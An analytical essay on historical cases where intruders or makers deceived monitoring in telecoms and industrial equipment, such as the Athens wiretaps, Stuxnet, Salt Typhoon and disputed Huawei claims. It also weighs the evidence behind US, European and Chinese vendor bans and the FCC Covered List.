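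In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, somebody installed software on three telephone exchanges belonging to Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. The software copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the operation from testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee and from technical documents.

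An upgrade in 2003 had given Vodafone's exchanges the part of Ericsson's lawful-intercept system that copies calls. Ericsson also sold an optional management program that keeps a list of every tap the operator has authorised. An auditor can compare this list with the taps in operation, and a running tap that isn't on the list is a good sign of illegal tapping. Vodafone had not bought the program, so it had no list to check the taps against.

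The intruders altered 29 of the exchange's roughly 1,760 blocks of software while it was running. They could do this because Ericsson had designed the exchange so that engineers could repair it without cutting off calls. Whenever one of the chosen phones was in use, the exchange sent a copy of the call to another mobile phone that the intruders had registered.

To stay hidden, the intruders' software kept the list of tapped numbers in a part of memory that the rest of the exchange had no record of. It also changed the command that lists running programs to leave out the ones involved in tapping. Technicians normally check that software is intact by printing a short fingerprint of each block, but Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders falsified those fingerprints too, so that the exchange would appear healthy. A disguised command also let the intruders switch off the activity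 log and the alarm that should have warned that it was off.

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally blocked text messages from another operator. The failures triggered an automatic error report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers examined copies of the exchange's memory that the exchange saved at regular intervals, and found the tapped numbers and then the hidden code. The intruders had falsified the commands that technicians used every day, but not these saved copies. Vodafone removed the intruders' software on 8 March.

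Prevelakis and Spinellis think Vodafone could have found the taps much earlier. A statistical analysis of its call records might have shown that calls to the intruders' phones coincided with calls on the tapped ones. An automated monitor could find this pattern easily, although the records would have come from the compromised exchanges. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that intruders who control an exchange cannot also edit the evidence.

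It is still unclear who did it. The Greek company Intracom had written much of the exchange software for Ericsson under contract, so many people in Athens had the necessary skills. The intruders could also have worked remotely. Vodafone destroyed important evidence during the investigation by wiping access logs in an upgrade and throwing away visitor records. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy employee, but no court has publicly established who was responsible. The case is usually treated as a break-in, but the evidence does not rule out help from someone at Vodafone or Intracom.

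### Stuxnet and the 21-second recording

Stuxnet was malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it. The plant used Siemens controllers, which are small industrial computers that read sensors and operate valves and motors. The malware reached the plant on portable drives and engineers' computers, then rewrote the controllers' programs.

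The plant enriched uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, connected in groups called cascades. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how an early version of Stuxnet attacked the system that protected the cascades from dangerous pressure. The malicious code sat between the controller's electrical connections and its normal program. At first it passed every signal through unchanged. When the plant reached certain conditions, the code recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it operated the valves itself.

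The normal program kept running, but on false readings. The control room's screens and any automatic alarms received the recording. The protection system's readings reached the control room through the compromised controller, so operators had no accurate readings from that system to compare with the recording.

It is less clear how well the deception worked. Langner writes that the results of the pressure attack are unknown, and that the attackers later switched to changing the centrifuges' speed. The damage usually credited to Stuxnet came after that switch. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant*, a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. At 164 centrifuges per cascade, that is about 1,800 machines, though not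 all necessarily broke. These losses are decent evidence that the later sabotage worked, but little evidence either way on whether the 21-second recording fooled anyone.

According to the same account, operators might also have missed the sabotage because these centrifuges often break anyway. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put the normal failure rate as high as 10% a year, and people who replace broken machines all the time have less reason to suspect an attack.

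A small Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet in 2010 while investigating an Iranian customer's computer that kept restarting. The security company Symantec later traced an earlier version to 2007. As far as the public record shows, nobody at Natanz discovered the malware by noticing that the readings were wrong.

Siemens has faced some suspicion over Stuxnet. The New York Times reported in 2011 that the company had worked with an American government laboratory in 2008 to look for weaknesses in its controllers, work that could have helped Stuxnet's designers. Siemens said this was routine and meant to make its products safer. There is no public evidence that it knowingly helped with the attack.

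### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who broke into telephone and internet companies around the world. US officials say the group works for the Chinese state, which China has repeatedly denied (Insurance Journal, 2024). The group breached at least nine major American providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). According to the FBI, the campaign began in 2019, went undetected until 2024 and reached organisations in more than 80 countries (Fortune, *Salt Typhoon Chinese hacking campaign spreads to hundreds of firms*, 2025).

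The best public technical account of the intrusions is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, which agencies from a dozen other countries co-signed. It dates the intrusions to at least 2021. The intruders had considerable success with flaws that were already public, one of them since 2018, and the agencies had not seen them use a previously unknown flaw. They also exploited weak passwords and moved from one company to another through trusted connections. They collected traffic mostly from Cisco routers, but also exploited flaws in products from Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The agencies do not suggest that any of these makers cooperated.

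Once inside, the intruders copied traffic, including administrators' logins, which helped them take over more equipment. They also erased logs, switched logging off, and stopped routers from sending logs to central servers. They did some of their work in a part of the router that operators seldom monitor, and some of it appeared in the logs as if it had come from inside the network. NSA, CISA and FBI do not report that the intruders falsified traffic totals, so the campaign is good evidence that intruders suppress telemetry but much weaker evidence that they fabricate it.

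An automated monitor can sometimes detect this sort of interference because a router that suddenly stops sending logs is suspicious. The agencies advise operators to look for signs that someone has disabled logging and to compare a router's logs with traffic records from other equipment. They also recommend checking the router's software against fingerprints supplied by its maker. Like attestation, this check helps only if the maker is honest.

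The intruders often compromised mail servers or administrators' accounts to find out whether anyone had noticed them. An operator who discusses an investigation over the compromised network may therefore warn the intruders.

#### Access to wiretap systems

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The intrusion reached the systems telephone companies use to carry out wiretaps, according to Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026). It also let the hackers target the communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

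A wiretap system is valuable to a foreign intelligence service even if it never listens to a call, because the list of targets could show which of its agents the FBI has identified. In Athens, the intruders used the exchange's wiretapping function to create their own taps. The public statements about Salt Typhoon describe the theft of information about existing taps, but do not establish that the hackers created new ones as the Athens intruders did.

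In another breach, in 2026, hackers entered the FBI's own network for managing wiretaps and other surveillance. The FBI opened an inquiry into abnormal activity on the network on 17 February and later classified the breach as a major incident, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes the hackers as linked to China. Investigators have looked at Salt Typhoon in particular, but officials have not formally named a group, according to SOFX's *FBI wiretap network breach may have exposed China's own U.S. spy operations*.

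#### How T-Mobile found the intruders

The length of the intrusions varied a lot. Cisco reported one case in which the hackers kept their access for three years before anyone detected them, according to ComplexDiscovery's *FBI classifies Chinese breach of wiretap surveillance system as major incident*. T-Mobile seems to have done much better. Its security staff first became suspicious when accurate logs from some of its routers showed commands that an intruder would use to explore a network.

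The intruders came through another company's connection and impersonated a trusted router at the edge of T-Mobile's network, according to TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026). SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that, after months of searching, the company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Washington state and cut the cable of a compromised system. T-Mobile says the hackers never reached customers' calls or messages, but TeleSemana notes that it has not published enough detail for outsiders to check this.

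#### The campaign in 2026

An FBI official said in February 2026 that the threat from Salt Typhoon was "still very much ongoing". In August the House Select Committee on China published *Stranger Pings* (2026), the results of an inquiry begun in March 2025 into China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. These three state-owned Chinese telephone companies had kept equipment in American data centres after losing permission to provide some services. The committee concluded that their presence could have helped the Salt Typhoon campaign. A China Mobile network had appeared at least 192 times in internet routes to Salt Typhoon's servers over four days in September 2024.

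Defense One notes that the committee did not consider this definitive proof of a link or allege that staff at China Mobile's American subsidiary knew about the hacking. A network's owner can carry traffic to a criminal's server without knowing it. The Chinese embassy accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to go after Chinese companies.

The committee also found that China Telecom's American subsidiary kept no independent records of its traffic, so its employees could not tell whether the parent company had changed the routes that passed through their equipment. This does not show that the parent did anything wrong.

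### Cameras that Russian intelligence watched

Cameras are sensors, and intruders can use them without altering the pictures. In May 2025 the NSA, Britain's NCSC and security agencies from nine other countries described a Russian military intelligence campaign against internet-connected cameras. It began as early as March 2022. The hackers looked for cameras that answered requests over the internet, then tried default passwords and guessed others.

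In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, about four-fifths were in Ukraine and most of the rest were in neighbouring countries. The agencies thought the hackers probably used cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations to track aid going into Ukraine. They did not say how many cameras the hackers got into, who made the cameras or how investigators discovered the targeting.

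The hackers used their access only to read data, so the case is not evidence that anyone falsified video. The owner of a hacked camera still saw an accurate picture, and an automated monitor that checked the picture for tampering would have found nothing wrong.

### Three disputed allegations about vendors

The evidence that Huawei or other manufacturers in China have sabotaged equipment is much more contested. Three quite different allegations have received particular attention.

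In April 2021 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant described a confidential report that the consultancy Capgemini had written in 2010 for KPN, the former Dutch state telephone company. KPN used Huawei equipment and wanted to understand the risks. According to the newspaper, Capgemini found that Huawei's staff, including some in China, could enter KPN's mobile network without authorisation, listen to any of its customers and see which numbers the police were tapping. KPN replied that it had never found Huawei to have taken customers' data, and that no supplier had unrestricted access to its network. Huawei denied any wrongdoing.

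The Capgemini report is evidence about what Huawei's staff could do, but De Volkskrant did not show that they had listened to anyone. KPN's denial is somewhat reassuring, but its value depends on how well KPN recorded what those staff did in its network, and outsiders have not been able to examine such records.

Bloomberg alleged in April 2019 that Vodafone had found hidden backdoors in Huawei equipment in Italy between 2009 and 2011, in home internet routers and parts of the fixed-line network. Vodafone had asked Huawei to remove the backdoors from the routers, and Huawei said it had, but further tests showed that they were still there.

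Vodafone confirmed that it had found vulnerabilities but rejected Bloomberg's description of them. The supposed backdoor was Telnet, a widely used method of controlling a device remotely, which Vodafone said engineers had failed to remove after development. Vodafone had no evidence of unauthorised access. It said the problems had been fixed by 2012, but Bloomberg's sources said some had lasted longer. Huawei called the vulnerabilities mistakes. They are good evidence of poor workmanship, and Huawei's failure to remove Telnet when asked makes it worse. But the public evidence does not show that Huawei left Telnet in on purpose, or that anyone used it.

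Supermicro, an American company that designs servers, has had many of its circuit boards made in China. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese military agents had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to the company's boards. It said that the altered servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the chips connected to a component that lets administrators monitor and control a server remotely. If that was true, an attacker could have interfered with the readings that a data centre uses to monitor its machines.

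Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt Apple and Amazon. An outside firm that Supermicro hired to test its boards found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, which it said relied on 17 sources, and published further allegations in 2021. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, though a single one could have settled the argument, so it is reasonable to treat the story as unproven and probably wrong in at least some important respects.

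### Break-ins and sabotage by makers

These cases give some support to a common claim in the dispute over Huawei, that proven deception of monitors has come mainly from break-ins to equipment made by trusted companies rather than from sabotage by the manufacturer. Athens, Stuxnet and Salt Typhoon all involved suppressed or false readings, and none has been publicly traced to a decision by Ericsson, Siemens or Cisco. None of the three disputed allegations is a confirmed case of sabotage by a manufacturer.

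Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that deceived inspectors by recognising an official emissions test and reducing pollution while the test was running. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road with portable instruments. The company later pleaded guilty in the United States.

Espionage by a maker has also been proven in the case of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought the company and arranged for many of its machines to produce codes they could break. The full story became public only in 2020, when journalists obtained internal histories of the operation. The operation involved reading messages rather than falsifying data, but it shows that a maker can deceive its customers for decades.

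Some incidents do not fit neatly into either category. By September 2019, hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers had broken into SolarWinds, an American company whose software monitors computer networks. They added malicious code to an official update that went out in spring 2020, and about 18,000 customers installed it. SolarWinds was a victim, but for its customers the effect was much like sabotage by the maker, because the update came from SolarWinds with a valid signature. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden also describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and adding hidden access.

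### Secret evidence and selection bias

People who worry about Huawei can reasonably reply that competent sabotage would leave little public evidence. A government that discovered the sabotage might also keep quiet to protect its sources, or to watch what the attacker did next.

In December 2021, Bloomberg cited sources who said Australian intelligence officials had discovered in 2012 that a Huawei software update contained malicious code. The code reportedly recorded communications on a telephone company's network and deleted itself after a few days. Huawei denied the allegation. If the report is true, the code destroyed evidence that could have proved it, and the governments involved have published nothing that would let outsiders verify it. In 2020, American officials told allies that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through lawful-intercept systems. Huawei also denied this,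 and the officials did not publish their evidence.

The absence of public proof is still some evidence against a backdoor in Huawei equipment. The United States spent years trying to persuade its allies to stop buying from Huawei, and a working backdoor would have strongly supported its case. The Snowden documents show that the NSA had broken into Huawei's computer systems, partly to look for links to the Chinese military, so it had better access than most investigators. But intelligence agencies keep useful discoveries secret. The House committee's report, for example, has a classified annex, and outsiders cannot know whether it would change this assessment.

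Selection bias makes it hard to learn much from counting known cases. A case can enter the count only if somebody discovers it, identifies the cause and makes it public, and these steps are probably much more likely for some attacks than for others. Suppose that there have been ten serious break-ins and ten cases of sabotage by makers, and that 30% of the break-ins but only 2% of the sabotage cases become public. The expected public record is three break-ins and 0.2 cases of sabotage. The chance that no sabotage case becomes public is

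0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

or about 82%. An observer might conclude that makers never sabotage equipment, although it happened exactly as often as break-ins. With 100 cases of sabotage, the chance that none becomes public falls to about 13%. The percentages are invented, but they show why an empty record is better evidence against widespread sabotage than against a few carefully chosen operations.

The intruders in the known cases were probably less competent than those who remain undetected. The Athens intruders disrupted text messaging, and Stuxnet spread to computers where outsiders could find it. Intruders who avoid such mistakes are less likely to be discovered, whether they work for the equipment's manufacturer or break in from outside.

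Companies and governments add to the problem by withholding information. The Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million, and Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that blaming telephone companies encourages them to hide incidents. Insurance Journal noted in 2024 that the companies thought to be Salt Typhoon's main targets had said little. CISA commissioned a report in 2022 that found serious weaknesses in US telephone networks, then withheld it from the public for four years, according to Gallagher. In 2025, the NSA, CISA and FBI still called the intruders' initial means of access a "critical information gap".

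Incident counts also depend on which networks were investigated. Western agencies and companies wrote most of the detailed public reports, and they investigated networks full of Western equipment. America's largest telephone companies had little Huawei equipment, so hackers who attacked them would mostly have encountered products from Cisco and its Western competitors, regardless of whose products were better. A fair comparison would need to account for how many devices each maker had in use and how carefully investigators had examined them, which no public count of incidents does.

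## Vendor bans and the reasons given for them

The United States, Britain, Germany and several other countries have restricted what Chinese suppliers can sell, although nobody has publicly proved that Huawei or ZTE sabotaged a customer's equipment. A ban is good evidence that a government thought the risk was too high, but much weaker evidence that anyone has found compromised equipment, because most of the published reasons would justify a ban even if nothing had been found.

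### Judging a supplier by who can compel it

The main argument for a ban is that inspection can't guarantee that equipment is safe or will stay safe. British inspectors spent a decade on Huawei's products without being able to rule out a backdoor, and a maker can alter a clean device with its next update. The customer therefore has to trust the maker's future behaviour. The maker's own honesty is not much protection if a hostile government can order it to cooperate and keep quiet about it. On this view, a government should judge a supplier by who can compel it. Customers can't see secret orders, but they can find out who owns a company, which country's laws bind it and whether the courts there would let it refuse.

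A high-risk vendor, in this sense, is a supplier that a government restricts because a hostile state might direct it, even if the company has done nothing wrong. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications, used this reasoning in *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026). It agreed with a trade association that Congress or national security agencies had found all the companies concerned to be under the control, direction or influence of foreign adversaries. This finding is about the companies' relationships, so it would hold even if their products had no flaws.

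The argument is reasonable, but it leaves several questions open. A state that can order sabotage may never do so, since getting caught could ruin one of its biggest exporters. The conclusion also depends on the customer. An American buyer has good reason to prefer Cisco to Huawei, but a buyer in a country that trusts neither Washington nor Beijing might worry about both, particularly after learning that the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG. And a government that knows one supplier is riskier than another still has to decide how much to pay to avoid the riskier one.

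### What each American measure reaches

Congress first restricted the government's own purchases. A 2018 defence law barred federal agencies from buying certain equipment made by five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the radio maker Hytera. The law later also barred agencies from signing contracts with companies that relied on such equipment, but companies with no federal business could still buy it.

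The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, signed in 2020, extended the restrictions to networks that depend on public money. It created the FCC's Covered List of equipment and services that Congress or a national security agency has judged an unacceptable risk. According to National Law Review's *FCC Bans Chinese Radiofrequency Devices* (2023), companies may not spend federal subsidies on anything listed. The FCC (2021) also required subsidised carriers to remove listed equipment they already had, a process known as rip-and-replace. Carriers that received no subsidies could still buy listed equipment.

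In November 2022 the FCC closed most of that gap by refusing to approve new models. Almost every digital device emits some radio energy, so makers need the FCC's authorisation to import or sell it, whoever the customer is. For Huawei and ZTE, the refusal covered all telecoms and video surveillance equipment. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, it covered only equipment meant for public safety, government buildings, critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. But the FCC would not approve telecoms or video surveillance equipment from these three for any use until it had accepted a plan to keep that equipment out of the prohibited uses, and by June 2026 it had accepted none. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld most of the rules but threw out the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure as "unjustifiably broad".

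Models approved before the 2022 rules stayed on sale until the FCC barred their import and marketing in a notice of 26 June 2026. The ban took effect on 16 July, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import ban expanded by FCC*. The FCC accepted an argument from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that the older models were often functionally identical to the banned ones. The think tank's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) describes the change as closing a loophole. Small security firms objected to the cost, and one told the FCC that all of its revenue came from Hikvision products. The limits on use still apply, so a dealer can sell an older Hikvision camera to a shop but not to a police station. Anyone who already owns the equipment can keep using it.

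In July 2026 the FCC extended its restrictions to parts. Under *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), it will not approve a device containing "logic-bearing" hardware from a listed company if it would have refused the device had that company made it. The definition covers nearly all chips and circuit boards, since it includes any digital part with timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles a second. It excludes housings, simple resistors and bare motors. The FCC decided not to ban listed companies' software and firmware for now, citing a lack of support in the comments and the difficulty of enforcement. This is a large omission for monitoring, because firmware often determines what a sensor reports.

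The parts rule took effect on 13 October. Nine days later the FCC used it for the first time, against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Smalley (2026) reports in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* that the FCC pointed to HiSilicon's marketing, which described the chips as designed for surveillance and able to detect faces. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the products potential spyware. Face detection is an ordinary feature of security cameras. It would be useful for spying, but it isn't evidence that either device sent pictures to anyone. The law firm Wiley points out in *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 briefing, that manufacturers have no central list of every company whose parts will trigger the ban.

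### From named companies to foreign-made products

Until December 2025, every entry on the Covered List named a company. The FCC then began listing whole categories of product made outside the United States, whoever makes them. Badgi (2026), in *The FCC Covered List*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats this as a shift from restricting specific high-risk suppliers to restricting entire categories of foreign technology, with consequences for American businesses and supply chains as well as security. The FCC (2026) published the list in this form on 20 August:

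| Entry | Added | Basis | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, ZTE | 2021 | Company | Mainly networks |
| Hikvision, Dahua, Hytera | 2021 | Company and use | Cameras and radios |
| Kaspersky | 2022, 2024 | Company | Security software |
| China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Pacific Networks | 2022 | Company | Network services |
| Drones and their critical parts | December 2025 | Place of production | Sensors and the aircraft that carry them |
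| Equipment named in a 2024 defence law, including DJI's and Autel's | December 2025 | Company | Cameras, drones and communications |
| Consumer routers | March 2026 | Place of production | Home networks |
| Digitalsystem Technology | July 2026 | Company | Network services |
| Power inverters | July 2026 | Place of production | Power equipment, often with built-in sensors |
| Advanced robots | July 2026 | Place of production | Mobile machines that carry sensors |

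Sensors appear mostly in the entries for cameras and drones. Mondaq's *FCC adds all foreign produced uncrewed aircraft systems and UAS critical components* lists navigation systems, sensors and cameras among the drone parts covered. The August list had no separate entry for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. But in July the FCC had proposed, in *Seek Comment on Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026), to stop imports and sales of some drones it had already approved. The proposal would cover foreign drones that carry lidar, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US*. Kaspersky's software is also part of the sensing layer, since an antivirus program watches a computer and reports what it finds.

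The router entry covers only consumer routers that people install at home, so it does not affect the large routers whose traffic records telephone companies use to monitor their networks. The entries for Huawei and ZTE cover those companies' large routers, but an Ericsson or Nokia router built in Europe remains legal.

A product counts as domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States and, in most cases, American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that a device designed in America but assembled abroad therefore counts as foreign. The rule treats all foreign countries alike, although most people in the industry understand China to be the target.

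#### Exemptions

Makers can apply to the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which exempts a product for a limited time. In return, they must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. By late April 2026 the government had approved routers from Netgear, Adtran and Amazon's Eero brand. It has also exempted toy drones and, until 2028, drones that the military has cleared. In October the FCC let a company change the hardware of an already approved robot. According to the headline of TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*, this benefited Intel and its foreign-made factory robots.

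Software updates also needed an exemption. Rules the FCC (2025) adopted in October 2025 prohibited changes to approved equipment if the changed version would fall under the Covered List. Once the FCC listed foreign-made drones and routers, those rules would have stopped their makers from issuing security patches for models already in American homes, even though the router listing was meant to keep hackers out. The FCC waived the prohibition for such updates, and the waivers now run until 2029.

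#### The narrowing for power inverters

An inverter converts direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many inverters also measure their output, report it over the internet and accept commands. A compromised inverter could therefore disrupt the power supply and misreport its output.

The FCC added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List on 28 July 2026 and narrowed the entry on 20 August, which *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) describes as a reversal. The FCC dropped inverters not designed to work in parallel with the grid because the Department of War had concluded that they could generally do only local harm, which is a sensible security reason. The FCC also clarified that the entry covers inverters with wired connections as well as wireless ones.

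The other exemption, for inverters that qualify for a domestic manufacturing tax credit, is harder to justify on security grounds. The Department of War reasoned that by granting the credit, Congress and the president had decided to treat these inverters as American. Qualifying has some bearing on who could compel the supplier, because the credit excludes products made with material help from certain foreign entities, but it shows nothing about the software inside an inverter.

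### What the FCC has published as proof

The FCC can add equipment to the Covered List only after a determination by Congress or a national security body. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the FCC does not re-examine the threat. A listing therefore reflects what officials decided, with no independent check of the evidence by the FCC. The FCC (2026) received the determinations on inverters and robots from a group of government agencies on 27 July and listed both products the next day. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes the government as using the list in place of the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules.

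In its July order on parts, the FCC wrote that a listed company could "potentially introduce malicious logic" into a chip. It cited research showing that such attacks are possible, including the tiny Trojan that Yang, Hicks and colleagues built, and explained that antivirus programs and firewalls are not designed to detect changes in silicon. These points fit the evidence from chip inspection, but they would apply equally to a chip from a trusted company. The order treats Huawei's chips differently because of the earlier judgement about Huawei itself.

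The order also mentions real attacks, but they are poor evidence of sabotage by a manufacturer. The FCC cites AcidRain, malware that wiped satellite modems across Europe in 2022, as an example of the harm that compromised logic in hardware can do. Viasat, the American operator of that network, reported that the attackers broke in through a badly configured remote-access system and then sent destructive commands to the modems.

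The determination on routers likewise cited three hacking campaigns linked to China, Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, according to Morrison Foerster. For inverters, the government cited the potential for remote access and surveillance, and for robots, their growing use in guarding critical infrastructure. These are concerns about types of equipment, and none is a published finding that a manufacturer planted something in its products, though agencies may have secret evidence.

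### Britain, Germany and the European Union

The British government's ban on Huawei grew out of inspections of the company's equipment. In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. Six months later it replaced these limits with an order to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers the legal power to enforce this, and in October 2022 they used it to issue directions to 35 operators. The government's published reason was that it had lost confidence in verification, and it did not claim to have found a backdoor.

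Britain has dealt with surveillance cameras separately, telling government departments in November 2022 to stop installing them at sensitive sites if the maker was subject to China's intelligence law. This directly applies the argument about who can compel a supplier, since the test is which law binds the company.

In July 2024 Germany's interior ministry negotiated an agreement with the country's mobile operators, who would remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks, the central part that connects calls and data, by the end of 2026. The operators have until the end of 2029 to replace the two companies' management software in the networks of base stations and the links that connect them. A law that took effect in December 2025 gave the ministry wider powers to prohibit components without the operators' agreement.

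The German deal lets operators keep Huawei's antennas and base stations, which makes it much cheaper than Britain's approach. New, independent management software should stop Huawei from issuing commands or editing collected data through its own control system. But the base stations would still produce the measurements, and the central software cannot verify them, so the deal protects an automated monitor better against data altered after collection than against false measurements at the source.

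The European Union has so far relied mainly on advice. It recommended restrictions on high-risk suppliers in 2020, and in 2023 the European Commission said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. Member states could ignore the advice, and many did. In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to make such restrictions binding. Mobile operators would have three years to remove key components after the EU named a supplier as high-risk. The proposal also covers other critical sectors, including drones and surveillance equipment, so it could affect sensors as well as networks. The European Parliament and the member states must approve it before it becomes law.

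### China's restrictions on foreign products

China applies similar reasoning to Western suppliers. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using cybersecurity products from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. According to Reuters' sources, officials feared the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. These products include firewalls and programs that look for intrusions, so the restriction covers both automated monitors and the equipment that supplies their data.

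Chinese officials have also restricted network equipment and components. In 2023 the country's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron, citing serious security problems that it did not describe in public. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that buyers of Nokia and Ericsson equipment had to submit it to long security reviews, and that the suppliers did not know the criteria.

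China has published no more proof than the United States has, but the Snowden documents gave it some grounds for suspicion by revealing that the United States had tampered with equipment in transit. Each government can reasonably exclude any supplier that its rival could compel, even if no supplier on either side has ever sabotaged anything.

### Break-ins to approved equipment

Salt Typhoon collected traffic mostly from Cisco routers, so a ban on Chinese vendors would not have stopped it. The same is true of Volt Typhoon, another campaign cited in the determination on consumer routers. The US Justice Department said in 2024 that most of the hijacked routers in a network Volt Typhoon used were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. A rule about where companies make new routers would not patch them.

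Supporters of bans can fairly reply that a ban is meant to deal with dishonest makers, and that other rules can deal with poor security. This is a good defence of the restrictions on Huawei but a weaker one of the router listing, whose published reasons depend heavily on break-ins. If break-ins are the main worry, requiring every maker to supply updates for ten years might well achieve more.

### Country of origin as a measure of risk

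CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications companies, argues that the FCC should target identifiable threats instead of restricting products broadly. Project DISCO adds that equipment made in a close American ally does not raise the same concerns as equipment made elsewhere. CCIA's researchers estimate that the FCC's 2026 actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the agency adopts further proposed rules. These figures should be read with some caution because CCIA represents companies that would bear much of the cost.

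There is a case for considering where equipment is made. Someone can tamper with a device at the factory whatever its brand, and a banned company can sell under a new name or through a partner more easily than it can move production to the United States. Goel and colleagues note that the FCC has investigated alleged sales of listed equipment under other brands.

But the present rules are sometimes stricter on routers that carry less risk of Chinese control through a chip. In its July order the FCC declined to ban parts from every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, because it had little evidence to support such a ban and commenters had described enormous practical difficulties. An American-built home router can therefore contain a chip from an unlisted Chinese company, provided that enough of its other parts are domestic, while a router built entirely in Japan from Japanese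 parts needs special permission.

### Security and trade protection

China's commerce ministry calls the new listings discriminatory and accuses the United States of overstretching national security, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026). The ministry has an obvious interest in saying so, but Goel and colleagues, who are American lawyers, make a related point when they describe the FCC as the "tip of the spear" for security-driven industrial policy. Companies that want an exemption must promise to move production.

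Carr's own defence gives the critics some support. At a press conference on 30 September 2026, he said the process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*). In a statement with the July order, he wrote that more than $4 billion had gone to American drone and related companies since the listings, and that dozens of companies had committed to making routers in the United States. These are economic benefits, and they don't show that the new drones and routers are harder to compromise.

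The government can answer that dependence on foreign factories is itself a security risk, because a hostile state could cut off supplies in a crisis. The determination on inverters lists this danger alongside hacking. It is a legitimate reason to build factories at home, but it is separate from the claim that a foreign device might send false readings. Moving a factory to Texas reduces dependence and makes it harder for a foreign state to tamper with devices on the production line, but it does little to prevent tampering through the firmware if a foreign parent company still writes it.

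### Fewer suppliers

A ban can also make monitoring less reliable by leaving operators with fewer makers to compare. Suppose that an operator has three counters on the same traffic, each from a different maker. Two of the makers each have a 1% chance of being compromised, and the third, which the government distrusts, has a 5% chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least two counters are false is

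0.01² + 0.05 × (2 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.01²) = 0.00109

or about 0.11%. Now suppose that the government bans the third maker and no other is available, so one of the remaining two supplies its counter as well. The probability of a false majority rises to 1%, about nine times higher. In this example, the ban would reduce the risk only if the distrusted maker had more than a 50% chance of being compromised.

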